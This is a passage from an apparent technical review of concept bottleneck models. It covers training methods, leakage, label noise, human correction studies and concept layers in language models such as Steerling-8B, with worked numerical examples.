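Here σ turns a score into a probability. In one photograph the jay has lowered its crest, and *g* misses it. A person who knows what to look for sets "crest" to 1, and *f* recomputes the probability:

| | Blue plumage | Crest | Black collar | Score | Probability of blue jay |
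|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own values | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| After the correction | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The correction changes only this prediction. The weights stay the same, so the model will probably make the same mistake on the next jay with a lowered crest.

Overwriting a concept can change the label because the concepts lie between the photograph and the label. A network can also predict concepts alongside the label, and in Koh and colleagues' tests this worked slightly better than ignoring concepts. But overwriting "crest" in such a network doesn't change the label, because the network doesn't use its predicted concepts to compute it.

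### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Independent:** *f* learns from the true concept values, and *g* learns separately to predict them. In use, *f* receives *g*'s estimates, which it has never seen before.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s estimates.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses). A larger λ makes the units follow their names more closely.

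They tested the methods on CUB-200, using 112 of its attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee x-rays. The x-ray model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

| Training | Wrong species | Typical error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

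The bottleneck cost some accuracy on birds and none on x-rays, where radiologists already use these concepts to assign the grade.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced estimated concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best because its *f* had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse because its units no longer matched their names well enough for true values to help.

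In the sequential and joint bird models, *f* reads raw scores instead of probabilities, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. To correct a concept that was present, Koh and colleagues therefore set its score to the 95th percentile of its scores in training. When *f* read probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error rose to 22.4%.

A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong. Many species share a concept such as blue plumage, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. The owner of the bird classifier could expect a bottleneck to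 give some protection against reliance on feeders, but far from complete protection.

### Who supplies the concepts

In CUB-200 the concept labels came from human annotators, who often disagreed. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, for example, all of them were given that label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that this gives every training photograph of a species the same concept values. A jay with its crest lowered is still labelled as crested, and a unit can score well on that concept by detecting the species without using the crest.

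Language models can write the list of concepts instead. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) prompted one to name concepts for each class, then used an object detector to mark which of them appeared in each photograph. They generated the list for one dataset five times, and the overlap between any two lists averaged only 0.48, where 1 means identical. People who checked the detector's positive marks found that 91% were right. But the detector looked only for concepts listed for the photograph's own class, and training treated all other concepts as absent. When people checked a sample of these other concepts to which the trained model responded strongly, they could see 73% of them in the photograph.

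*Post-hoc* bottlenecks start from a trained network, so they don't need concept labels for the whole training set. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a simple way to build one. Someone collects photographs with and without blue feathers, and software averages the network's representation *h* over each group. If the averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0), their difference has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for blue feathers. The concept's value is then σ(*h* · direction + constant), and only the final predictor needs training.

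Even these examples are unnecessary with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that CLIP's representation of the words "blue feathers" can serve as the direction. This works only if CLIP also processes the images.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that post-hoc models are often much less accurate than the original network. The variant in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) therefore adds a *residual* path, which lets *h* influence the label directly and accounts for what the concepts leave unexplained. This restores accuracy but makes corrections less effective. Suppose the residual path subtracts 2.5 from the jay's score because the head looks flat. Correcting "crest" then raises the score only to 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, a probability of 0.38, so the model still does not classify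 the bird as a jay. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a path may respond to the same concept the user is trying to correct.

### Leakage

Information can also bypass the concepts without a separate path. Suppose "crest" is the only concept and the model has to tell blue jays from cardinals. Both have crests, so the true value doesn't distinguish them. But the unit outputs a probability, and joint training can push it towards 0.95 for jays and 0.85 for cardinals. A threshold at 0.9 then separates the two species. This is called *leakage*, which means that a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. If a person confirms that each bird has a crest, every value becomes 1, and the model classifies every cardinal as a jay.

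Skirzyński and colleagues measured the damage on a task in which a model sorts their cartoon robots into two types. They knew the rule that determined each robot's type, so they could compare the concepts in that rule with lists of concepts that software had labelled or chosen.

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy without corrections | With every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
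| People's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Language model's list | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Every correction was right, yet on the automated lists the corrections made the models less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own concept probabilities to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though the rounding changed none of the models' yes-or-no answers. The models had been relying on the exact probabilities, which any correction replaces with 0 or 1.

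Long lists of concepts make the problem worse. Shi, Yan and colleagues note that with enough concept units, a linear classifier can recover the original network's predictions even if the units' directions are random. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its units represent the concepts they are named after.

One remedy for leakage is to train *f* independently on concept values of exactly 0 or 1. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, describe this as much more resistant to leakage but much less accurate. They instead replace the concept layer with text. A multimodal model writes several captions for each picture, a program deletes class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone. They call this leakage-free by construction because the classifier never receives the image. The classifier could still learn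 that captions with the word "feeder" usually describe jays, but a person can find that word and delete it.

Stopping leakage doesn't help if the list lacks a concept that the task requires. In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues trained the model on six of ten foot shapes. With every listed concept corrected, it classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. Three other designs, which pass extra information from the image to the label, also failed to beat an ordinary network on this task.

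### Errors in the concept labels

A bottleneck model also depends on the concept labels used to train it. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a share of the concept labels in CUB-200 at random before training, then measured accuracy with and without perfect corrections.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy without corrections | With every concept corrected |
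|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 58% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4% | 53.1% |

With 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy across the 112 concepts fell only from 96.5% to 91.6%, but that means about nine wrong concepts per photograph instead of four. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the drop, and for 189 of the 200 species, these included all five concepts that mattered most to the prediction.

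At moderate noise, perfect corrections recover much of the lost accuracy, though a user would have to check every concept. At 40% noise, even perfect corrections leave the model less accurate than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels. When some corrections were wrong, models trained on noisy labels also lost more accuracy than those trained on clean ones.

Park and colleagues reduced the damage slightly with *sharpness-aware minimisation*. Before each training step, this method shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point for the step. This produces a model whose loss changes little when its weights change. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points with 20% of labels flipped, and by one point with 40%.

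Locatello and colleagues found noisy labels less harmful, but they used labels mainly to choose among finished models. In a concept bottleneck, every label shapes the layer that makes the prediction. A majority vote within each species would remove most scattered mistakes, but not those that many annotators share.

### Making one correction go further

Checking every concept takes a long time. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a standard model needed 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy on CUB-200. Several methods try to reduce this number. In the experiments below, the corrections came from the datasets' true concept values, not from people.

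The simplest method is to choose the order of questions well. Software can start with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, which for the jay is the black collar, at 0.6. Setting it to 1 raises the score only to −0.4, so the model still rejects the jay. Software can instead start with the concept that most influences the label, which here is the crest, and that one answer is enough for the model to accept the jay. But an influential concept may already be right, so choosing by uncertainty also has an advantage.

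Singhi and colleagues use each answer to update related concepts as well. If a user confirms a white wing, a white belly becomes more likely. A small extra network learns such relationships from the concept labels and revises every value that the user hasn't set. On CUB-200, the method reached 93.9% accuracy after about 16 corrections instead of 24. The dataset probably favours this method, because the majority vote gives all birds of a species identical concept labels, whereas a bird with unusual plumage could mislead the network.

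In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) describe a system that stores the representation of each photograph the model got wrong, together with the correction. If a new photograph's representation is close enough to a stored one, the system applies the same correction automatically. They tested it on a version of CUB-200 modified to contain photographs similar to the corrected ones. Accuracy rose from 5% to 89% on photographs that matched a stored mistake, and from 64.8% to 69.1% over the whole test set. Further training on the same data raised overall accuracy more, to 74.7%, but stored corrections are easier to undo.

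A model could also use fewer concepts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange concepts in nested sets, like Russian dolls, with a separate label predictor for each set. They rank the concepts before training, always adding the one with the highest value of

information about the label − average information shared with the concepts already chosen

After choosing "red breast", this rule would skip "red chest" and might choose a beak shape instead. On CUB-200, accuracy was 40.9% with the first 8 concepts, 71.8% with the first 32 and 73.2% with all 112. Correcting the first 16 concepts raised accuracy to 88.7%.

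Chen and colleagues also claim that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, *K*. Their proof requires that if each set is *r* times as large as the one before, the probability of needing the next set is multiplied by 1/*r* each time, which is 0.5 for sets that double. On CUB-200 they measured a factor of 0.96. If that figure applies to doubling sets, then under their theorem the number of checks grows as about *K*^0.95, almost as fast as if every concept were checked.

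In the paper's most striking result, three corrections made the prediction of "attractive" almost perfect on a dataset of celebrity faces. This result also needs checking, because the dataset has 40 attributes including "attractive" and the paper lists 40 concepts, so the label itself may be among them.

### Revising the model instead of one prediction

Sometimes the concept list or its labels are wrong, and correcting one photograph at a time makes little sense. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how the weights would have turned out if certain concept labels, whole concepts or training examples had been different. They do this without retraining, by a method based on *influence functions*. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives the update for removing a concept from a single step of Newton's method:

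new weight ≈ old weight − gradient ÷ curvature

The gradient is that of the revised loss, and the curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. With a gradient of 0.6 and a curvature of 3, the weight falls by 0.6/3 = 0.2. If the loss is a parabola, this step gives exactly the weight that retraining would find. For a neural network, the result is approximate and should be most accurate when the revision is small.

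People can also restrict how *f* uses a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight for "has knees" to be zero or positive. A user might reasonably have believed this was right, but the true weight was negative. Accuracy without corrections rose because the model could not detect knees and stopped using that concept. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight, a loss that a test without corrections would have missed.

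### Corrections from generated labels on ImageNet

Shi, Yan and colleagues tested corrections on a much larger scale, with 4,751 concepts on ImageNet. Their model compares the concept values of an image with those of each class name and adds up the five largest contributions. For each test image, they added a fixed amount to the value of every concept labelled as present. This raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%, correcting 41% of the wrong predictions and making 2.7% of the right ones wrong. On CUB-200, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%.

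These corrections came from the generated concept labels, not from people. The detector had looked only for concepts on the list for each image's true class, so the labels contain information about that class. In a related test, the researchers switched off every concept outside the true class's list. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5%, even though the model received no information about which listed concepts were visible. Most of the gain from corrections could also come from information about the class. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled which label went with which unit, but shuffling also removes that information.

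Raising the values four times as much reduced accuracy to 77.3%, and replacing all the values with their 0 or 1 labels reduced it to 49.4%. Shi, Yan and colleagues attribute this last result to the loss of the original strengths and to concepts the detector had missed.

They also edited some class descriptions by hand. The model often chose "barbershop" for pictures of a barber chair, because it associated the concept "a customer" more strongly with the shop. In a sample of 100 pictures, giving both classes the same value for that concept corrected five predictions and made two correct ones wrong. This edit affects every picture the model compares with those classes, unlike a correction to one photograph.

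## What happens when real people correct concepts

In most tests of concept bottlenecks, the corrections come from a dataset and are always right. Cagliyan and colleagues even use the term "human intervention" for a test in which a program added a concept from the correct class to each caption. A real person has to notice the mistake, know the right value and decide whether to accept the new prediction. Only a few experiments have measured how well people do this.

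### Correcting emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with participants from the UK. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items under one of four conditions, and the model was right about eight of the ten. Nobody found out during the task whether their answers were correct.

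| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. For sparrows, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. Being able to change concepts added almost nothing to average accuracy. The best groups scored only three points above the 80% that someone would have scored by accepting every prediction.

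The sparrow comparison with the group that had no help may slightly understate the model's benefit. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in that group. The people who remained in it may have been unusually careful.

Seeing the concepts helped people catch some of the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time.

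People were also more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones, though they left most of the mistakes uncorrected. They changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The email concepts, such as "operational tone", were vaguer. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails.

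It is harder to tell whether the corrections improved people's decisions. Participants judged 88% of the sparrows correctly when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not (p < 0.001). For emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%). About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raises accuracy in the sparrow group to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049).

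That last comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups, and people who chose to use the controls may also have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that greater care can't fully explain the result, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for emails. But the email estimate also rose, from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds of a correct answer without help. Making corrections plausibly helped active users, but the study doesn't establish that it did.

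Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, each wrong concept reduced the odds that people would accept a correct label by about 28% if they couldn't change the concepts, but there was no such reduction if they could. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

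### Skin specialists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept correction with experts. They asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts and was right about 70% of the photographs. Every participant could change any concept's value with a slider.

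Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 adjustments, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. With so few participants, the study could only have detected a very large difference. It also had no group that worked without concepts or without the model, so it can't show whether the concepts or the model helped.

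The experts' changes generally improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the model's diagnoses. Koh and colleagues had seen clear improvements after two perfect corrections per x-ray. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model rely on different concepts, so people may correct values that have little effect on the prediction.

The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 82% of the 88 cases where they changed nothing, and in 66% of the 32 cases where they changed something. Furby and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who made no changes trusted the model too much, while those who made changes were better at judging when to trust it. But the disagreement could also have come first, since an expert who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to try the sliders.

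For a second study, the researchers recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of blackjack. From the second game on, a model suggested moves. Some participants had a model that was about 99% accurate in testing, and others had one that was about 81% accurate. Some saw only the suggested move, some also saw concepts such as the total value of their hand, and some could change those concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

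With the better model, people who saw concepts chose the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 people who could change them did so. Furby and colleagues conclude that showing concepts has a similar effect on accuracy whether or not people can change them, which fits the averages from Bogani and colleagues' larger studies.

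On moves where players changed concepts, their agreement with the model rose from 77% with its first suggestion to 83% with its last. Accuracy seemed to improve only with the weaker model, so Furby and colleagues warn that changing concepts can lead to misplaced trust. Some of this agreement may not reflect trust, because players may have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted.

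In both studies, people generally changed fewer concepts as they went on. The blackjack players made fewer changes to concepts the model had right, but kept making about two changes per move when it had concepts wrong. In about two thirds of their changes, players set a concept to an in-between value or changed the same concept more than once, which suggests that they were unsure of the right value or were exploring how the model responded. After that, they may have used the sliders only to fix real mistakes, although the novelty could also have worn off.

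Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier system that recommended documents and let users edit the concepts in their own profiles. These edits improved recommendation accuracy by 20–47%. Users of such a system know their own interests best, whereas a blackjack player or a doctor can be wrong about the concept.

### How many concepts people can handle

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to keep the task manageable, while the standard bird model has 112. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested longer lists with 125 online workers who had little background in machine learning. Participants looked at photographs of places and marked the listed concepts they could see. Software added up the weights of the marked concepts to score each of four types of place, such as a bedroom.

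| Concepts on the list | Share of visible concepts that people marked | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction matched by the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

The researchers chose photographs for which the correct concepts always gave the model's prediction, so perfect answers would have scored 100% in the last column, but people's mistakes lowered the score by more than a third. Another group saw example photographs instead of concepts and guessed the model's prediction correctly 60.0% of the time, taking only 11.6 seconds per photograph.

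Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people would want, given that longer lists explained more of the model's predictions. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

If a model uses fewer concepts, a person or a program has to choose them. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, built a bird classifier that can work with any selection from 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or bill shape. During training, it received random selections and a second list marking which concepts were in use, so it could distinguish a concept that someone had left out from one that was absent in the bird. When software chose the most informative concepts for each photograph, six were enough to reach the model's best accuracy, 76.1%.

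Barker and colleagues asked 30 people to select the relevant concepts for 30 bird photographs each. At every number of concepts tested, the model was less accurate with people's selections than with random ones. Participants often chose general properties such as shape and bill length. They rarely chose nape colour, and some said they found such concepts hard to understand. Participants weren't necessarily bird experts, and the test measured how useful the concepts were to this model, not how well they would help a person identify a bird.

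Concept names matter too. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman et al. (2025) changed a model so that its internal features matched their names better. Participants in a user study found the new concepts significantly easier to interpret, though the model became slightly less accurate.

### When the person is unsure

A photograph may not show the property that someone is trying to correct. In the earlier blue jay example, setting "crest" to 1 raised the probability of a jay to 0.88. If the bird's head is partly hidden, though, a person may only be able to say that it "probably" has a crest. The probability of a jay is then 0.83 if software converts "probably" to 0.9, but 0.60 if it uses 0.6.

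The people who originally labelled CUB-200 marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". When Collins and colleagues used these answers as corrections, the number they assigned to "probably" sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. How they distributed the doubt also mattered. Someone may be unsure whether a beak is dagger-like or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made corrections much less useful.

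To avoid this guesswork, Collins and colleagues had their own participants drag bars to give each plausible answer a probability. Most participants gave reasonably accurate probabilities, but a few gave very inaccurate ones. The most common probabilities were 0% and 100%, perhaps because people ignored unlikely options and rounded likely ones up to certainty.

Models trained only on yes-or-no labels handled uncertain corrections badly. Training them on uncertain labels helped, but too much simulated uncertainty made them worse. They still had difficulty with real people's answers. Participants never saw how the model responded to their answers, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have noticed when a correction made the prediction worse.

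### Removing a concept from the whole model

A person can also change how a model uses a concept in every prediction. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers did this for nine models, each trained on misleading photographs. For example, every training photograph of a keyboard contained a cat, but the test photographs of keyboards did not. Participants saw the ten concepts that counted most towards "keyboard" and deleted any that seemed irrelevant. They didn't see any accuracy scores until they had finished all nine models, so they could not overfit to a score, as the people editing film-review models had.

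Deleting a concept sets its weight for that class to zero. Suppose the score for "keyboard" is 2 × keys + 3 × whiskers. A photograph of a keyboard without a cat might have a value of 0.9 for keys and 0 for whiskers, so it scores 1.8 with or without the deletion. The deletion mainly stops photographs of cats from scoring as keyboards. The researchers also tried rescaling, which increases the remaining weights to keep their total the same. In this example, the weight for keys would become 5, and the score would rise to 4.5. In a separate test where the researchers already knew the misleading concept, deletion raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and deletion with rescaling raised it to 75.0%.

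The user study gave these results for the class with misleading training photographs:

| Change to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Delete concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Delete the concepts users chose | 71.9% |
| Delete the concepts that most improve test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Retrain on photographs like those in the test | 82.4% |

Participants deleted 3.7 concepts per model on average and took 34 seconds. All 30 participants improved average accuracy across the nine models, and eight of them improved every model. These figures don't show whether the changes harmed predictions for other classes.

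A replication, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), supported most of the original paper's claims but not the benefits of editing. In its user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% after people deleted concepts. Accuracy still fell to 74.7% when software chose the deletions based on their effect on accuracy, so people's choices were probably not the main problem. The models also started from a much higher accuracy than in the original study, which suggests the two tests differed in some important way. The original result is encouraging, but other researchers can't yet count on the same gain.

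If deletion works, it takes far less effort than correcting each case. A deletion takes half a minute and affects every later photograph, while Bogani and colleagues' participants made about ten changes for ten sparrows without changing the model. Deletion may also require an easier judgement. Most people know that cats are irrelevant to keyboards, but few know which properties best separate 200 species of bird. But deletion can't help when a model misses the crest in one photograph, and a bad deletion affects every later photograph.

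Deleting a concept also doesn't undo what the rest of the model learned from misleading data. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra therefore use the deletions to create extra labels for individual training examples, then retrain the model to rely less on the unwanted concepts. In tests with both real and automated expert feedback, this worked significantly better than earlier retraining methods.

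## Concept layers in language models

A general language model deals with almost every subject people write about, so a concept layer for it needs far more concepts than the 112 in the standard bird model, and more labels than people could supply. Researchers who have built such layers leave most of the labeling to software.

### A concept layer for classifying text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them to classify reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, one class at a time. A second model turned each concept and text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists was the concept's label for that text. This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets, which have 560,000 texts, while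 labelling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

Similarity is a rough guide, so the researchers then set a label to zero whenever ChatGPT had written the concept for a class other than the text's. With RoBERTa, this raised average accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The resulting model's accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary model's on all four datasets and slightly higher on two.

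This correction also puts the right answer into the concept labels, as in the ImageNet test by Shi, Yan and colleagues. If ChatGPT listed "slow service" as a concept for bad reviews, a good review that complains about slow service is labeled zero for that concept, which makes the unit's name less reliable.

People took part only in the evaluation. They rated how well each unit's concept matched the texts that activated the unit most, and compared explanations from different models. Sun and colleagues report an average rating 1.5 times that of earlier methods. They also built a version that generates text and lets users control the output through its concept units.

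### How Atlas produced 33,732 concepts

The company Guide Labs went much further with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights that had a concept layer from the start of training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. The concepts came from a pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages:

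1. **Tagging:** Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, mostly of around 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each passage 10 to 15 tags in its own words. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. **Merging:** Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence, and the software dropped about 17,000. Mistral named the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
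3. **Labelling:** A smaller model learned from 2.3 million of the tagged passages to assign concepts to any text. It then labelled 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

People designed this process but carried out little of it. The researchers decided what kinds of tags Mistral should write for each type of text, set the thresholds, and wrote short lists of labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related content. These lists account for about 126 of the 33,732 concepts, and the researchers did not check the others individually.

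The final labels are fairly weak. Mistral rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's labels for new passages averaged 2.94. Mistral also wrote the tags and named the clusters, so its ratings may miss its own mistakes. On small samples, though, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

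### Whether people recognise the concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names in a small human study. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest *lift*. A word's lift is its frequency in passages with that concept divided by its frequency in all passages. If "landlord" is one word in 500 in passages about tenancy law and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100.

Nine people looked at these lists for 100 concepts and wrote their own names for the concepts, without seeing the names from Atlas. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and no coherent concept in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

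| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Mistral evidently named these concepts at least as well as people did. But the study covered only 34 concepts, 0.1% of the total. It also examined the text that Atlas had labelled, not Steerling-8B, so it doesn't show that the concepts inside the trained model match their names.

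### How concept contributions add up to a score

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any order. For each blank, the network computes a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. The score of each possible token is a weighted sum of these numbers. The concept layer sits just before this last step and splits *h* into three parts:

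*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

- The known part covers the 33,732 Atlas concepts. Each has a direction and an activation between 0 and 1, and the layer adds up the directions multiplied by their activations.
- The unknown part works in the same way, but its 101,196 concepts have no names or labels. The model forms them during training.
- The residual is whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the other two parts.

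In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each token. To see how the sum works, suppose *h* has only two numbers, (1.0, 1.2), and the weights for the word "deposit" are (2, 1):

| Part | Activation | Direction | Share of *h* | Contribution to "deposit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (known) | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| One unknown concept | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
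| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Total | | | (1.0, 1.2) | 3.2 |

If someone sets the activation of "tenancy law" to 0 and leaves everything else unchanged, the score falls by exactly 2.0, to 1.2. The software has to keep the residual at its old value, because a residual recalculated as whatever was left of *h* would include the removed part and return the score to 3.2.

### What the exact sum establishes

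Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this decomposition is exact. It would be equally exact for random directions, because the residual always makes up the difference. The sum therefore shows how much each direction adds to a score, but not what the direction means. In their example, a "sports" concept also carries hidden information about gender. Its calculated contribution would be correct even though its name is incomplete, which is the problem of leakage again.

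The link between a direction and its name has to come from training. Atlas labels apply to whole passages, so the model calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once among a passage's blank tokens. With three blanks and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

Training pushes the result towards 1 if Atlas assigned the concept to the passage and towards 0 otherwise. A second loss term trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct what the labelled ones leave out, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups.

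For much of training, the software also replaced some of the model's concept activations with the Atlas labels, so that the rest of the network couldn't easily use the activations to carry other information. This seems to matter a lot. In a smaller test model, the match between concept names and their most favoured words scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the researchers phased out the replacement completely during the first stage of training, compared with 3.7 when they kept half of it.

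In Steerling-8B, this match averages 3.77 on a scale where 4 means that most of the words fit the name and 3 means that many do not. Mistral gave these ratings too. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, so the activations carry much of the information in the labels.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The model's score is a sum that includes each concept's contribution, so removing a concept with a non-zero contribution does change the score, which answers part of the objection. But the concept layer comes after 32 ordinary layers, and the sum doesn't explain why those layers activated a concept such as "tenancy law".

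### How much bypasses the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much predictions depend on the concept layer by adding up the absolute values of the three contributions and calculating the share that comes from concepts. In the "deposit" example, the share is 2.5 / 3.2, or 78%. For Steerling-8B it averages 87.6%, which leaves about 12% for the residual.

This figure counts known and unknown concepts together. In the example, the only named concept supplies 63% of the total, not 78%. The named concepts' share is therefore at most 87.6% and could be much lower. The measure can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the known concepts contribute +10, the unknown ones −9 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 95%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

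An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only the known and unknown parts to the output. When Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller test model, its accuracy at choosing plausible endings for short texts levelled off around 31%, compared to 36% with the residual, which they therefore kept.

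Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the trained Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible. Steerling-8B's training randomly dropped parts of the residual, which discouraged the model from depending on it, whereas a model trained without a residual has to learn everything through its concepts.

The unknown concepts resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder, because someone has to name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them by looking at the words each one favours most. The unknown concepts include ones for British spellings, "you" in six languages and corrupted characters. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30 and known ones 0.35–0.45. A language model rated the two groups about equally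 clear.

### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

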